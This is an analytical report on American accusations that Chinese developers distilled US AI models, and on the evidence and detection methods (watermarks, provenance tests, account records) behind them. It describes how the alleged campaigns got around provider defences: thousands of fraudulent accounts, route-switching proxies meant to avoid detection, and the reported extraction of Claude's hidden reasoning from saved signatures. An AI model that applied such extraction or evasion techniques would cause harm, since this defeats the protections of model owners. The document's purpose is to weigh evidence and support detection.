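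The position of Apex Enterprise Solutions, another of the seven, is even less clear. News reports describe it as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, though BIS's rule does not name a parent. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) refers to documents about billion-dollar prepayments for computing rentals. Such payments could come from a cloud customer reserving capacity abroad, which was generally lawful at the time, or from a buyer financing chips for shipment to China. BIS used the same sentence for all seven companies, so readers cannot tell whether it had separate evidence about Apex or listed it for its dealings with Megaspeed.

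Neither department had announced charges against Megaspeed when the listing took effect. If prosecutors bring a case, they will have to specify which chips moved, where they went and who arranged it.

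## Can it be proved that one model was trained on another's output?

An accusation of distillation usually makes three claims: that a developer queried a rival's model against its terms of use, that it trained its own model on the answers, and that this training explains how good its model is. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others. A developer can collect a rival's answers to compare products and never train on them. It can also train on a rival's answers without querying the rival's model, because researchers publish collections of such answers. In 2023 a Stanford team publicly released 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

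The law also treats the claims differently. Querying a model through fake accounts breaks a contract and may be fraud. Under the cyber order's provision on users of stolen material, the developer must have received or used the material, so evidence of training would matter. The order and the trade-secret act also require a threat to national security or the economy, which is hard to argue if training on the answers barely improved the model.

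| Evidence | The developer queried the model | It trained on the answers | That explains its model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accuser's account records | Strong, if the accounts really belong to the developer | Indirect, from the kind of prompts | None |
| A model that gives another model's name or writes like it | None | Weak | None |
| Statistical tests of a model's behaviour | None | Weak to strong, depending on the teacher | None |
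| A watermark that survives training | None | Strong if found | None |
| A comparison of two models' weights | None | None, but it may show that one model started from the other | Some, if it did |
| The developer's own training records | Strong | Strong | Strong, if they cover a version trained without the answers |

### What the account records show

Anthropic published the most detailed public accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. It accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it believes the developers went through proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

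| Developer | Exchanges | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure indicators; timing that matched its public product plans |

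Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods may show only that the accounts used the same proxy service. The request metadata is much better evidence because Anthropic apparently traced it to people who work at the developers. Anthropic did not say which details identified them, so outsiders cannot judge how easily someone else could have left the same details. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. That is weak evidence of distillation, since any heavy user might want the newest model.

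The content of the prompts is some evidence of training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers that already existed. They also asked it to grade answers against a marking scheme and to suggest harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions. An ordinary customer would have little use for this material in bulk, but a developer could train a model on all of it. However, Anthropic's records don't show what happened to the answers after they left its servers. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it had a good opportunity to compare that model with the exchanges, but it published no comparison.

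Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It published totals, descriptions and one prompt that approximates those it saw. It gave technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so officials can check more than the public can. Industry partners also supported its findings in some cases, but their support is weaker evidence if they were watching the same proxy network.

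OpenAI had accused DeepSeek eleven days earlier in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek staff had written software to query American models automatically and collect the answers for training. Such code would be good evidence of intent, but to assess the claim, outsiders would need to see the code and learn how OpenAI knows who wrote it. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences and had been raising the issue privately since soon after DeepSeek released R1.

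Google reported in the same month that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any. But in April Mahmood, a policy analyst, told the House committee that all major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. He also stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out such an attack "to create its model R1", which turned an allegation about access to a model into a claim about how DeepSeek built its own.

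Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter dated 10 June 2026, two days after the Pentagon listed Alibaba. According to a Reuters report on the website of Euronext, the letter described more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is normal for a programmer, so the accusation depends on Anthropic having grouped the accounts correctly. Anthropic blamed operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab, a phrase that could cover anyone from a senior manager to a contractor. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

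The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, which would hold back its Chinese rivals. Osmonbekov (2026), writing about the Alibaba letter, connects the dispute to Anthropic's planned public share sale and to whether investors can count on its technical lead. Fortune's (2026) coverage of the February accusation raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, since AI companies routinely distil their own models. None of this makes the accusations false, and a company that misleads Congress takes a serious legal risk. But officials have good reason to examine the raw logs themselves before acting on a company's summary of them.

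### What a model's answers suggest

In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 model often told users who asked what it was that it was ChatGPT. Models learn what chatbots usually say from their training text, and the web has contained a great deal of ChatGPT's writing since 2023, but many people took the replies as proof that DeepSeek had copied ChatGPT. A year earlier, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies. An xAI engineer explained that the company had accidentally picked up ChatGPT's output from the web. Google's Gemini, when users asked in Chinese, sometimes gave the name of Baidu's chatbot. Because developers that have not copied a rival can easily end up with a model that identifies itself as the rival's, the likelihood ratio for this evidence is close to 1.

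DeepSeek gave the same explanation in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company wrote that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that it had not added such answers deliberately. Outsiders cannot check this without the training data.

Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, looked at writing style instead. It trained three classifiers to recognise text from four model families, those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and attributed a text only when all three agreed. In March 2025 it reported that the classifiers had attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI. It reported a false positive rate of 0.04%, but that rate covers only texts from the four families, so it does not measure how often a fifth developer's model would write like OpenAI's without having been trained on their output.

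Microsoft openly trained its Phi-4 model on synthetic text from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When Copyleaks tested Phi-4 for comparison, its classifiers found no match for 99.3% of the model's texts, which Copyleaks treated as a sign of independent training. The classifiers had therefore missed a documented case of training on OpenAI's output, so neither a match nor the lack of one is more than weak evidence about whether a model was trained on that output.

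A common ancestor can also make two models alike. If two developers train on the same public collection of a third company's answers, their models will resemble each other even though neither developer ever used the other's. A report by Cisco on Nvidia's Nemotron models gives a measured example. Nvidia built some of these models on Alibaba's Qwen weights, built others on Meta's Llama weights, and trained others from scratch. For each one, researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue of 1,159, of which 14.9% were Qwen models:

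| Nemotron models | Share of Qwen models among the most similar |
|---|---|
| Built on Qwen weights | 28.1% |
| Trained by Nvidia from scratch | 20.4% |
| Built on Llama weights | 3.9% |

The averages come in the right order, but treating an above-average share of Qwen neighbours as proof of copied weights would mean wrongly accusing Nvidia over models it trained from scratch. Those models may resemble Qwen because they share training text with it. Cisco cautions that its findings are consistent with the documented history but do not independently reconstruct it.

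### A provenance test, step by step

Researchers have designed statistical tests that try to separate a specific teacher, the model whose output somebody trained on, from these general resemblances. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect model with an older model from the same family, which shows what the suspect was like before the alleged copying. The test works as follows:

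1. Draw up a list of candidate teachers.
2. Put the same questions, about 200 from public collections, to every candidate and keep its answers.
3. Measure how surprising each answer is to the suspect and to the older model. The measure is the average of −log(p) over the words of the answer, where p is the probability that the model gives to each word.
4. Subtract the suspect's surprise from the older model's, and average the result for each candidate. The candidate with the largest drop is the likeliest teacher.
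5. Check that its lead over the runner-up is clearly larger than a threshold taken from known cases, and that a second set of questions gives the same answer.

With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Candidate teacher | Surprise to the older model | Surprise to the suspect | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

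After the alleged copying, A's answers became less surprising to the suspect model, and this drop was 0.18 larger than for any other candidate. If the threshold is 0.10, the test points to A. A simple measure of similarity would point to B, because B's answers are the least surprising to the suspect model, but they were already easy to predict before the alleged copying.

The researchers trained 19 small models on the output of three known teachers. They identified the true teacher every time it was among the four candidates. They also tested seven public models that they knew had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and picked it out of ten candidates for all seven.

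An accuser rarely knows that the true teacher is on the list, so the researchers repeated the tests without it, making "none of these" the right answer. For the seven public models, the lead fell on the correct side of the threshold in 26 of 28 comparisons. Six of the seven passed the full test when R1 was on the list, and none produced a false match when it was not. But the researchers set each threshold using the other models that learned from R1, and a real investigator would seldom have such a set of known cases.

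The test did much worse on the 19 small models when its thresholds were set without using the teacher in question. It still detected the true teacher for 13 of the 19 models, but when that teacher was removed from the candidates, it wrongly matched 5 of the 19 to another. The likelihood ratio is only 13/5, or 2.6, which would raise a 10% suspicion to about 22%. All 19 models had learned from some teacher, so these figures do not show how often the test would flag a developer that had copied nobody.

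The test did poorly without the teacher's written reasoning, too. The researchers detected only one of the seven small models that had learned from Llama 3.3, which does not write out its reasoning. When they used only R1's final answers, they failed to identify it as the teacher of any of the seven public models. This is a serious limitation, because the American companies that complain of distillation generally hide their models' full reasoning, so an outsider can test only with what they show. The test also needs the probabilities that the suspect model gives to other models' words. These are easy to get for an open-weight model, but many paid services do not provide them.

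Rawat and colleagues then tried the test on models whose history is unknown. It suggested that DeepSeek-R1 might have learned from OpenAI's o1 or from an early version of QwQ, an Alibaba model. R1 also seemed to use unusual typographical characters as o1 does, but the researchers described that as a cue and not as evidence that could stand alone. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model, the closest candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and the Alibaba model. The researchers thought all of these models might share some ancestry with o1, so the result does not necessarily mean that OpenAI copied its Chinese rivals. They also had no suitable older model for comparison, so they used GPT-2 XL from 2019. They called these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work.

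Unlike outside researchers, an accuser has a record of the exact answers it sold to the suspect's alleged accounts, and it can look for signs that the suspect's model learned from them. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a method that separated material used in distillation from other material with a score of 0.855, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Older methods scored below 0.5 on the same task. At that level of accuracy, a single answer would prove little, but consistent results across millions of logged exchanges could be strong evidence. If the suspect's model is open-weight, the accuser could run this check and let an independent expert repeat it.

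### Watermarks that survive training

A company can also prepare evidence in advance. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been watermarking text from new Claude models, partly because EU law now requires AI companies to mark AI-generated text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words would do equally well, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice, instead of a random number. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but somebody with the key can check whether a long text follows it.

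A model that learns from watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the watermark. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a way to find that trace using only answers that any paying customer could get from the suspect model. The researchers ask the suspect about 1,900 questions and calculate how a small separate model would have to change to write such answers. They do the same with the teacher's answers, watermarked with the real key and with 999 decoy keys that nobody used for the teacher's public output. They then remove the changes that any model would show from learning the subject, and rank the keys by how closely the remaining changes match the suspect's. If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the real key has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

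This gives the method a known false positive rate, which most other ways of detecting distillation lack. The researchers tested it on 1,200 distilled models for each setting of the watermark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the models when each choice of word depended on one preceding word, and 45% when it depended on three. An older method detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. At the 45% detection rate, a positive result is 450 times as likely for a distilled model as for one that wasn't distilled, so it would raise the probability of distillation from 10% to 98%.

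A negative result is much less informative, because even in the researchers' own tests many copied models escaped detection. Chang and colleagues also found several ways in which the signal fades:

* Diluting the training text. When 10% or less of it was watermarked, detection was no better than chance.
* Asking about the wrong subject. They trained their models on mathematics, and questions about code or general conversation revealed almost nothing.
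* Further training. After developers' usual trial-and-error training, the signal remained, but ordinary training on unrelated reasoning text reduced detection to chance.

An accuser could sometimes recover the signal after further training. The researchers detected 82% of those models at a 1% false positive rate, using the model's weights, the original training text and the easiest watermark setting. An outside tester would not have that text, but Anthropic would have logged at least its own side of the exchanges. Several of the companies it accuses also publish their weights.

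The watermark cannot help with the accusations of February and June 2026, because Anthropic introduced it afterwards. It may also be weakest where Anthropic reports the most copying. Anthropic mentions coding in its descriptions of both the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns of February, and code leaves little room for choice between equally good words. Anthropic also warns on a help page that the watermark may be unreliable for one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, if the customer changes the settings that control randomness.

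Even a clear positive result would show only that the model was trained on Claude's output. Other people who use Claude put watermarked text on web pages and in public datasets, and a developer might have trained on that. The dilution result suggests that a small amount picked up from the web would not trigger the test, although the experiments used far smaller training sets than a new model needs. Anthropic designed the watermark to contain nothing that identifies a customer, so an accuser would still need the account records to show how the text reached the developer.

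Recent tests that use no watermark need more caution. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained some models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, to learn how copied and independent models differ. They detected every copied model at a significance level of 0.02, which allows about one false alarm per 50 independent models, but they tried only one teacher and one type of student. *Stemma* (2026) tested whether two models are related using only the suspect's written replies, but it assumed that nobody had altered the suspect to evade the test, which a developer facing sanctions would have a strong reason to do.

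### Copied weights: Composer 2 and Pangu

Sometimes a developer starts from another company's weights and trains them further. This differs from training on a rival's answers, and it is easier to detect because much of the original model remains.

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, released a model, Composer 2, in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. According to *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a developer inspecting the tool's traffic found an internal model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Moonshot's head of pretraining then found that the two models had identical tokenizers, the components that split text into pieces for a model to read. He concluded that Composer 2 was almost certainly a further-trained version of Kimi, and publicly asked Cursor why it was not respecting the licence or paying fees.

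He was right about the model's origin. Cursor confirmed it within days, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and other measures. The suspicion about the licence did not hold up, as Moonshot announced that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partner. The internal name was the same sort of evidence as a hacker's careless login, since nobody at Cursor had a reason to plant it, but it could not show whether Cursor had permission to use the model.

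Without such a clue, investigators can measure how often two models choose the same next word. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that a derived model will resemble its parent more than unrelated models do. The researchers warn that heavy modification can hide a real relationship and that independently developed models may sometimes be very similar. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), other researchers applied this test to 176 models. The test identified 146 of 160 true relationships and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

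These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 2,200, but the estimate is very rough because it is based on a single false match. The ratio is far better than that of any test of distillation without a watermark. It applies to well-known families of open models, and an unusual new model might be harder to judge. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many other ways of tracing a model's parents have no proven limit on false matches, and proposes a method that has one.

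On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, based on a test whose error rate nobody had measured. Huawei had presented the model as its own work, trained on its own chips. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's method. Each of a model's many layers contains several tables of numbers that determine which words the model attends to. The group calculated how widely the numbers in each table were spread, plotted that spread from the first layer to the last, and compared the curves between models.

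The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also found that known descendants kept their parents' curves. In one case, Alibaba had converted an ordinary model into a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of its network for each word. The group believed Huawei had made the same conversion.

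This is real evidence, but nobody knows how strong it is. Different Qwen models scored up to about 0.9 against one another, so a similar training recipe might account for much of the match. The curves also change gradually from layer to layer, and two gradual curves can correlate strongly by coincidence, as the populations of two growing countries do. Twelve models are too few to show how often separately trained models would exceed 0.9. Pangu also had a different tokenizer from Qwen, and the group could only guess that Huawei had replaced part of the model to accommodate it.

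Another clue was a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, which zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese business site TMTPost. But the code that runs a model is separate from its weights, and developers often reuse open-source code. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that Huawei denied making Pangu by further training another company's model. Huawei also said in its statement that it had properly licensed and marked all its open-source components, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

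An anonymous person who claimed to work at Huawei then alleged that the company had used other firms' models to catch up with its rivals, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*. An insider's account could be the best evidence in the dispute, but nobody has publicly verified who the person was. HonestAGI's members are equally hard to identify, and its analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Huawei has not published saved copies of its model from early in training, which would probably settle the matter because a model that started from Qwen's weights would resemble Qwen most at the beginning.

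### Did the copying explain the ability?

Anthropic's February post states that the rapid progress of the accused developers depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The exchange counts it reports do not establish this. DeepSeek, the best known of the accused developers, accounted for less than 1% of those exchanges.

A small number of exchanges does not refute the claim either. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, a small Qwen model solved 39.8% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 53.4% after training on about 1,000 worked solutions from GPT-OSS-120B. With Llama 3.3 as the teacher, the same model reached only about 43%. The benefit depends heavily on the teacher and on what the student could already do, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges might help one developer a lot and another hardly at all. A large laboratory's model also starts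 from a much higher level than these small models, so it has less to gain from each answer.

Measuring training computation is a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor executive, about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model. That does not mean a quarter of its ability came from Kimi. Without Kimi, Cursor might have needed several times as much computation to reach the same level, or might have done nearly as well with another open model.

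The direct way to measure the effect of borrowed answers is to train the same model twice, with and without them. Only the developer has the data to do that. Outsiders could look for indirect evidence in the MiniMax case, where Anthropic says it observed the campaign from data collection to the new model's launch. The campaign's accounts concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. If MiniMax's new model improved sharply on those skills and only modestly on others, the borrowed answers would be a plausible cause, though MiniMax might simply have worked harder on the same skills. American officials' later accusation over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model faces the same difficulty.

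## Did the United States prove its case against Moonshot AI?

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces what users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot wrote that K3's overall performance still trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model.

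Within a week, American officials were talking about theft. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones and could impose sanctions for stealing from American companies, according to MeriTalk. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, posted on X that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of its K3 model" (Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026)). He also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist". Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

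The officials made four separate allegations and published very little evidence for any of them:

| Allegation | What officials disclosed in July | What they did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot collected answers from Fable | It had an internal platform that switched between routes into American models | How the government knew, which accounts Moonshot used, how many exchanges there were and when |
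| Moonshot trained K3 on those answers | Nothing beyond the accusation | Any test of K3 or record of its training |
| Chinese models contain American watermarks | Nothing beyond the accusation | Which models, whose watermark and how often the test gives false alarms |
| Moonshot used restricted Nvidia chips | The type of chip and one country | The seller, the data centre, the number of chips and the dates |

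CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) noted that Kratsios had not explained how the government learned of the distillation. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that he had also presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to develop K3.

Kratsios's most informative claim is that Moonshot had an internal platform that let it "quickly switch between multiple methods of access to avoid detection". An American AI company would see only requests arriving by one route and then another, and it would see the same pattern if a proxy service were switching routes for all its customers. To know that the platform belonged to Moonshot, the government would probably need an informant, an intercepted message or a copy of the code, any of which would be strong evidence of who was responsible.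 If officials only inferred the platform from the traffic, the claim adds little to what Anthropic had already published in February about Moonshot's accounts.

Moonshot was also a suspect before K3 came out. In April the State Department sent its diplomats a cable about Chinese companies taking technology from American AI laboratories, and the cable named Moonshot. That suspicion was reasonable, but it came partly from the same kind of account records, so it should not count as separate support for the July accusation.

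### The watermarks

A true watermark, which can be detected with a secret key, would be some of the best evidence possible. If that is what Bessent meant, K3 could not have picked up Anthropic's watermark from Fable, because K3 was released in July 2026 and Anthropic did not start watermarking Claude's text until August.

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and a Chinese model trained on enough of that text might carry a trace of the watermark. That would be evidence of copying Gemini, which is a different accusation from the one Kratsios made.

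Bessent may also have been using the word loosely, for example to describe models that give an American model's name when asked what they are. Such answers are weak evidence of copying. According to *Bessent warns Chinese AI firms could face US sanctions over IP theft*, he named no companies and offered no technical evidence. He promised the administration would look into the matter in the "coming days or weeks".

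The Treasury could have released much more evidence without revealing anything sensitive. It could have named the models, the owner of the watermark and the false positive rate, and had an independent laboratory repeat the test while the owner kept the key secret. An independent test of K3 would have been fairly easy, because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July.

### The chips in Thailand

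Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s located in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*). The law treats acquiring the servers differently from using GB300s in Thailand.

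Acquiring the servers would probably have broken export rules wherever they were. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are delivered to another country. If the servers were in China, smuggling would be the most likely explanation.

Renting time on somebody else's servers in Thailand was generally lawful in July. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill on remote access because the existing controls covered only physical exports. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Commerce Department's November rule, which closed that gap, also added licence requirements for chip sales to Thailand and four other countries. Kratsios treated both the purchase and the access as a breach, but the government would have had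 to show something more about the Thai data centre, for example that Moonshot owned it through a subsidiary or that the centre's operator knew the work was for the Chinese military.

Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used these chips to train models. He did not say that it had trained K3 on them. Even a proven chip violation would not be evidence that Moonshot had copied Fable.

The chip claim may still have been more useful to sanctions officials than the distillation claim. BIS can clearly add a company to the Entity List for chip smuggling, but perhaps not for distillation. Officials could also check the chip claim by asking Nvidia for serial numbers and the Thai authorities for an inspection, as they did with Megaspeed in Singapore. The government has not published the result of any such check on Moonshot.

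### The fifteen-day objection

Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before publication, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, responded on X. He pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry later made the same argument about the timing.

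The dates are not quite right. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an official British and American evaluation, puts K3's release on 16 July, though a day makes little difference. The error in Fable 5's date matters more. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Fable 5 was restricted on 12 June. Somebody must already have had access for there to be anything to restrict, so Fable was in use at least 34 days before K3 appeared.

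How many of those days Moonshot could have used depends on whether the restriction shut everyone out. If it did, Moonshot had a short period before 12 June and about two weeks in July. If some customers still had access, a proxy service with a stolen login could have kept collecting answers throughout June.

Xian is right that Moonshot could not have trained K3 from scratch in that time. DeepSeek's V3, a much smaller model, took about 57 days to train on 2,048 chips. K3's main training run must therefore have started before 1 July, and very probably before Fable was available to anyone outside Anthropic and its testers.

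But developers usually distil a rival's answers late in training, once the model has most of its general knowledge. Collecting enough answers would not have taken long. Anthropic later attributed to Moonshot more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, an average of about 250,000 a day. At that rate Moonshot could have collected a million answers in four days, although it might have been slowed by the stronger defences Anthropic introduced when it launched Fable 5.

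Training on them is quick as well. Suppose that each of the million exchanges is 5,000 tokens long and that K3 uses 100 billion parameters at a time (an assumption, since only the 2.8 trillion total enters the dispute). The rule of thumb used earlier for V3 gives:

6 × 100 billion × 5 billion ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations

DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, running at a third of their maximum speed, would finish that in a little over an hour. Several passes over the data with a model three times as large would still take less than a day. Most of the two weeks would go to choosing which answers to use, checking that the model had not got worse at other tasks, and preparing the release.

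The timeline makes it very unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable, but it does not clear Moonshot. A late round of training on Fable's answers is possible in two weeks and easy in five. Kratsios's phrase "for the development of" covers either kind of use. The difference matters under the cyber order, because a last-minute improvement is harder to present as a significant threat.

### Other replies

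Chow reported that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed enough time for distillation. Others objected to the accusation itself, which some called "political" or "reckless", and argued that distillation is not intellectual property theft because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Even if that is correct, the argument addresses only part of the charge, because the cyber order also covers confidential business information.

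China's commerce ministry said the American claims lacked "any actual evidence", according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It also called them a double standard, on the grounds that American companies distil Chinese models too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

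The ministry was right that officials had published hardly any evidence. Its denial does not help settle what Moonshot did, because the ministry would have defended a leading Chinese company whether or not the accusation was true. It also cited nearly 200 American startups that had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Their appeal is a reason for caution about sanctions, but it is not evidence about whether the accusation is true.

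### What the agencies and Anthropic published in September

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation by six Chinese companies. The agencies repeated the accusation that Moonshot had extracted data from Fable 5 to train K3, and said it had also used GPT-4o for an earlier model, K2 (SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

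The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the agencies' account as unusually specific about methods, which included fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip out identifying details, and systems that automatically switched routes when a company blocked one. That fits Kratsios's description of Moonshot's platform. But he and the agencies work for the same government and may well have relied on the same information, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Next Web mentions no test of K3 among the evidence. The agencies were cautious about state involvement, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

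Two days later Anthropic published its own account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic had the logs and good reason to support the Fable accusation, since it was the alleged victim and had been accusing Chinese rivals of distillation since February. Yet it said Moonshot's campaign targeted its Opus models, which rank below Fable. It wrote that only one case in the report involved Fable or Anthropic's more restricted Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it described was by another Chinese developer, Zhipu, which wanted Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of the model's safeguards.

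Anthropic's omission weakens the Fable accusation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the officials' statements had made the accusation 60% likely, and that Anthropic had an even chance of reporting the distillation if it had happened. Out of 100 such situations, Moonshot would have distilled Fable in 60, and Anthropic would have left it out in 30 of those. In the other 40, there would have been nothing to report. The accusation would therefore be true in 30 of the 70 situations where Anthropic reported no distillation of Fable, or about 43%.

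Anthropic might have had good reasons to leave this case out of its report, so the number does not fall further. It presented the report as a selection of cases, and the government may have asked it to protect a source. Moonshot could also have bought Fable's answers from a reseller. Anthropic's logs would then show the reseller's customers and nothing about Moonshot. Anthropic found that another Chinese company, SenseTime, had bought transcripts this way.

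### The narrower charge

Anthropic's report gives much stronger support to a different accusation, that Moonshot harvested answers from Claude Opus on a large scale. Anthropic attributed this campaign to Moonshot with high confidence.

The first was relaying, in which Moonshot passed some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers without telling them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, so, as with Alibaba, the accusation depends on Anthropic having grouped the accounts correctly.

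The second was extracting Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic does not show to customers in full. When Claude replies, it also sends a "signature", a reference that lets Anthropic's system look up the hidden reasoning if the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved the signature, opened a new conversation, induced Claude to turn the signature back into the full reasoning, and used the results to train its models.

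A model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret than the answers its owner sells, because the owner takes measures to hide the reasoning and a rival had to defeat them.

Outsiders could check the relaying without relying on Anthropic alone by comparing its logs with the records of Moonshot's customers. One customer was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company whose prompts contained internal code and live passwords. If such customers' records show that they sent those prompts to Kimi, and the same prompts are in Anthropic's logs, somebody in between passed them on. An investigator would then have to rule out that a third party, rather than Moonshot, did so. Anthropic notes that many of the conversations that Chinese developers fed into Claude had come through third-party services that route requests to different models, and a dishonest service might sell Claude's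 answers as Kimi's. The published description of the Moonshot case includes totals and examples, but not the account details that a customer or a rival expert would need to make this comparison.

Anthropic also did not specifically link the campaign to K3. For Alibaba, it listed the versions of Qwen that it believed had benefited, but for Moonshot it referred only to "its models". The total of 23 million exchanges covers May to July, so it includes some that came too late for K3. If Moonshot had sent them at a steady rate, about 19 million would have come before 16 July, but Anthropic did not publish a breakdown.

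Copying Opus alone would not explain K3's results either. K3 generally scored above Claude Opus 4.8 and below Fable 5 in Moonshot's own benchmarks, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A model trained on another model's answers can surpass that model only if its developer adds something else, which here could have been Moonshot's own research, another company's answers or both. Copying Fable would not fully explain the results, since developers preferred K3 to Fable for front-end coding.

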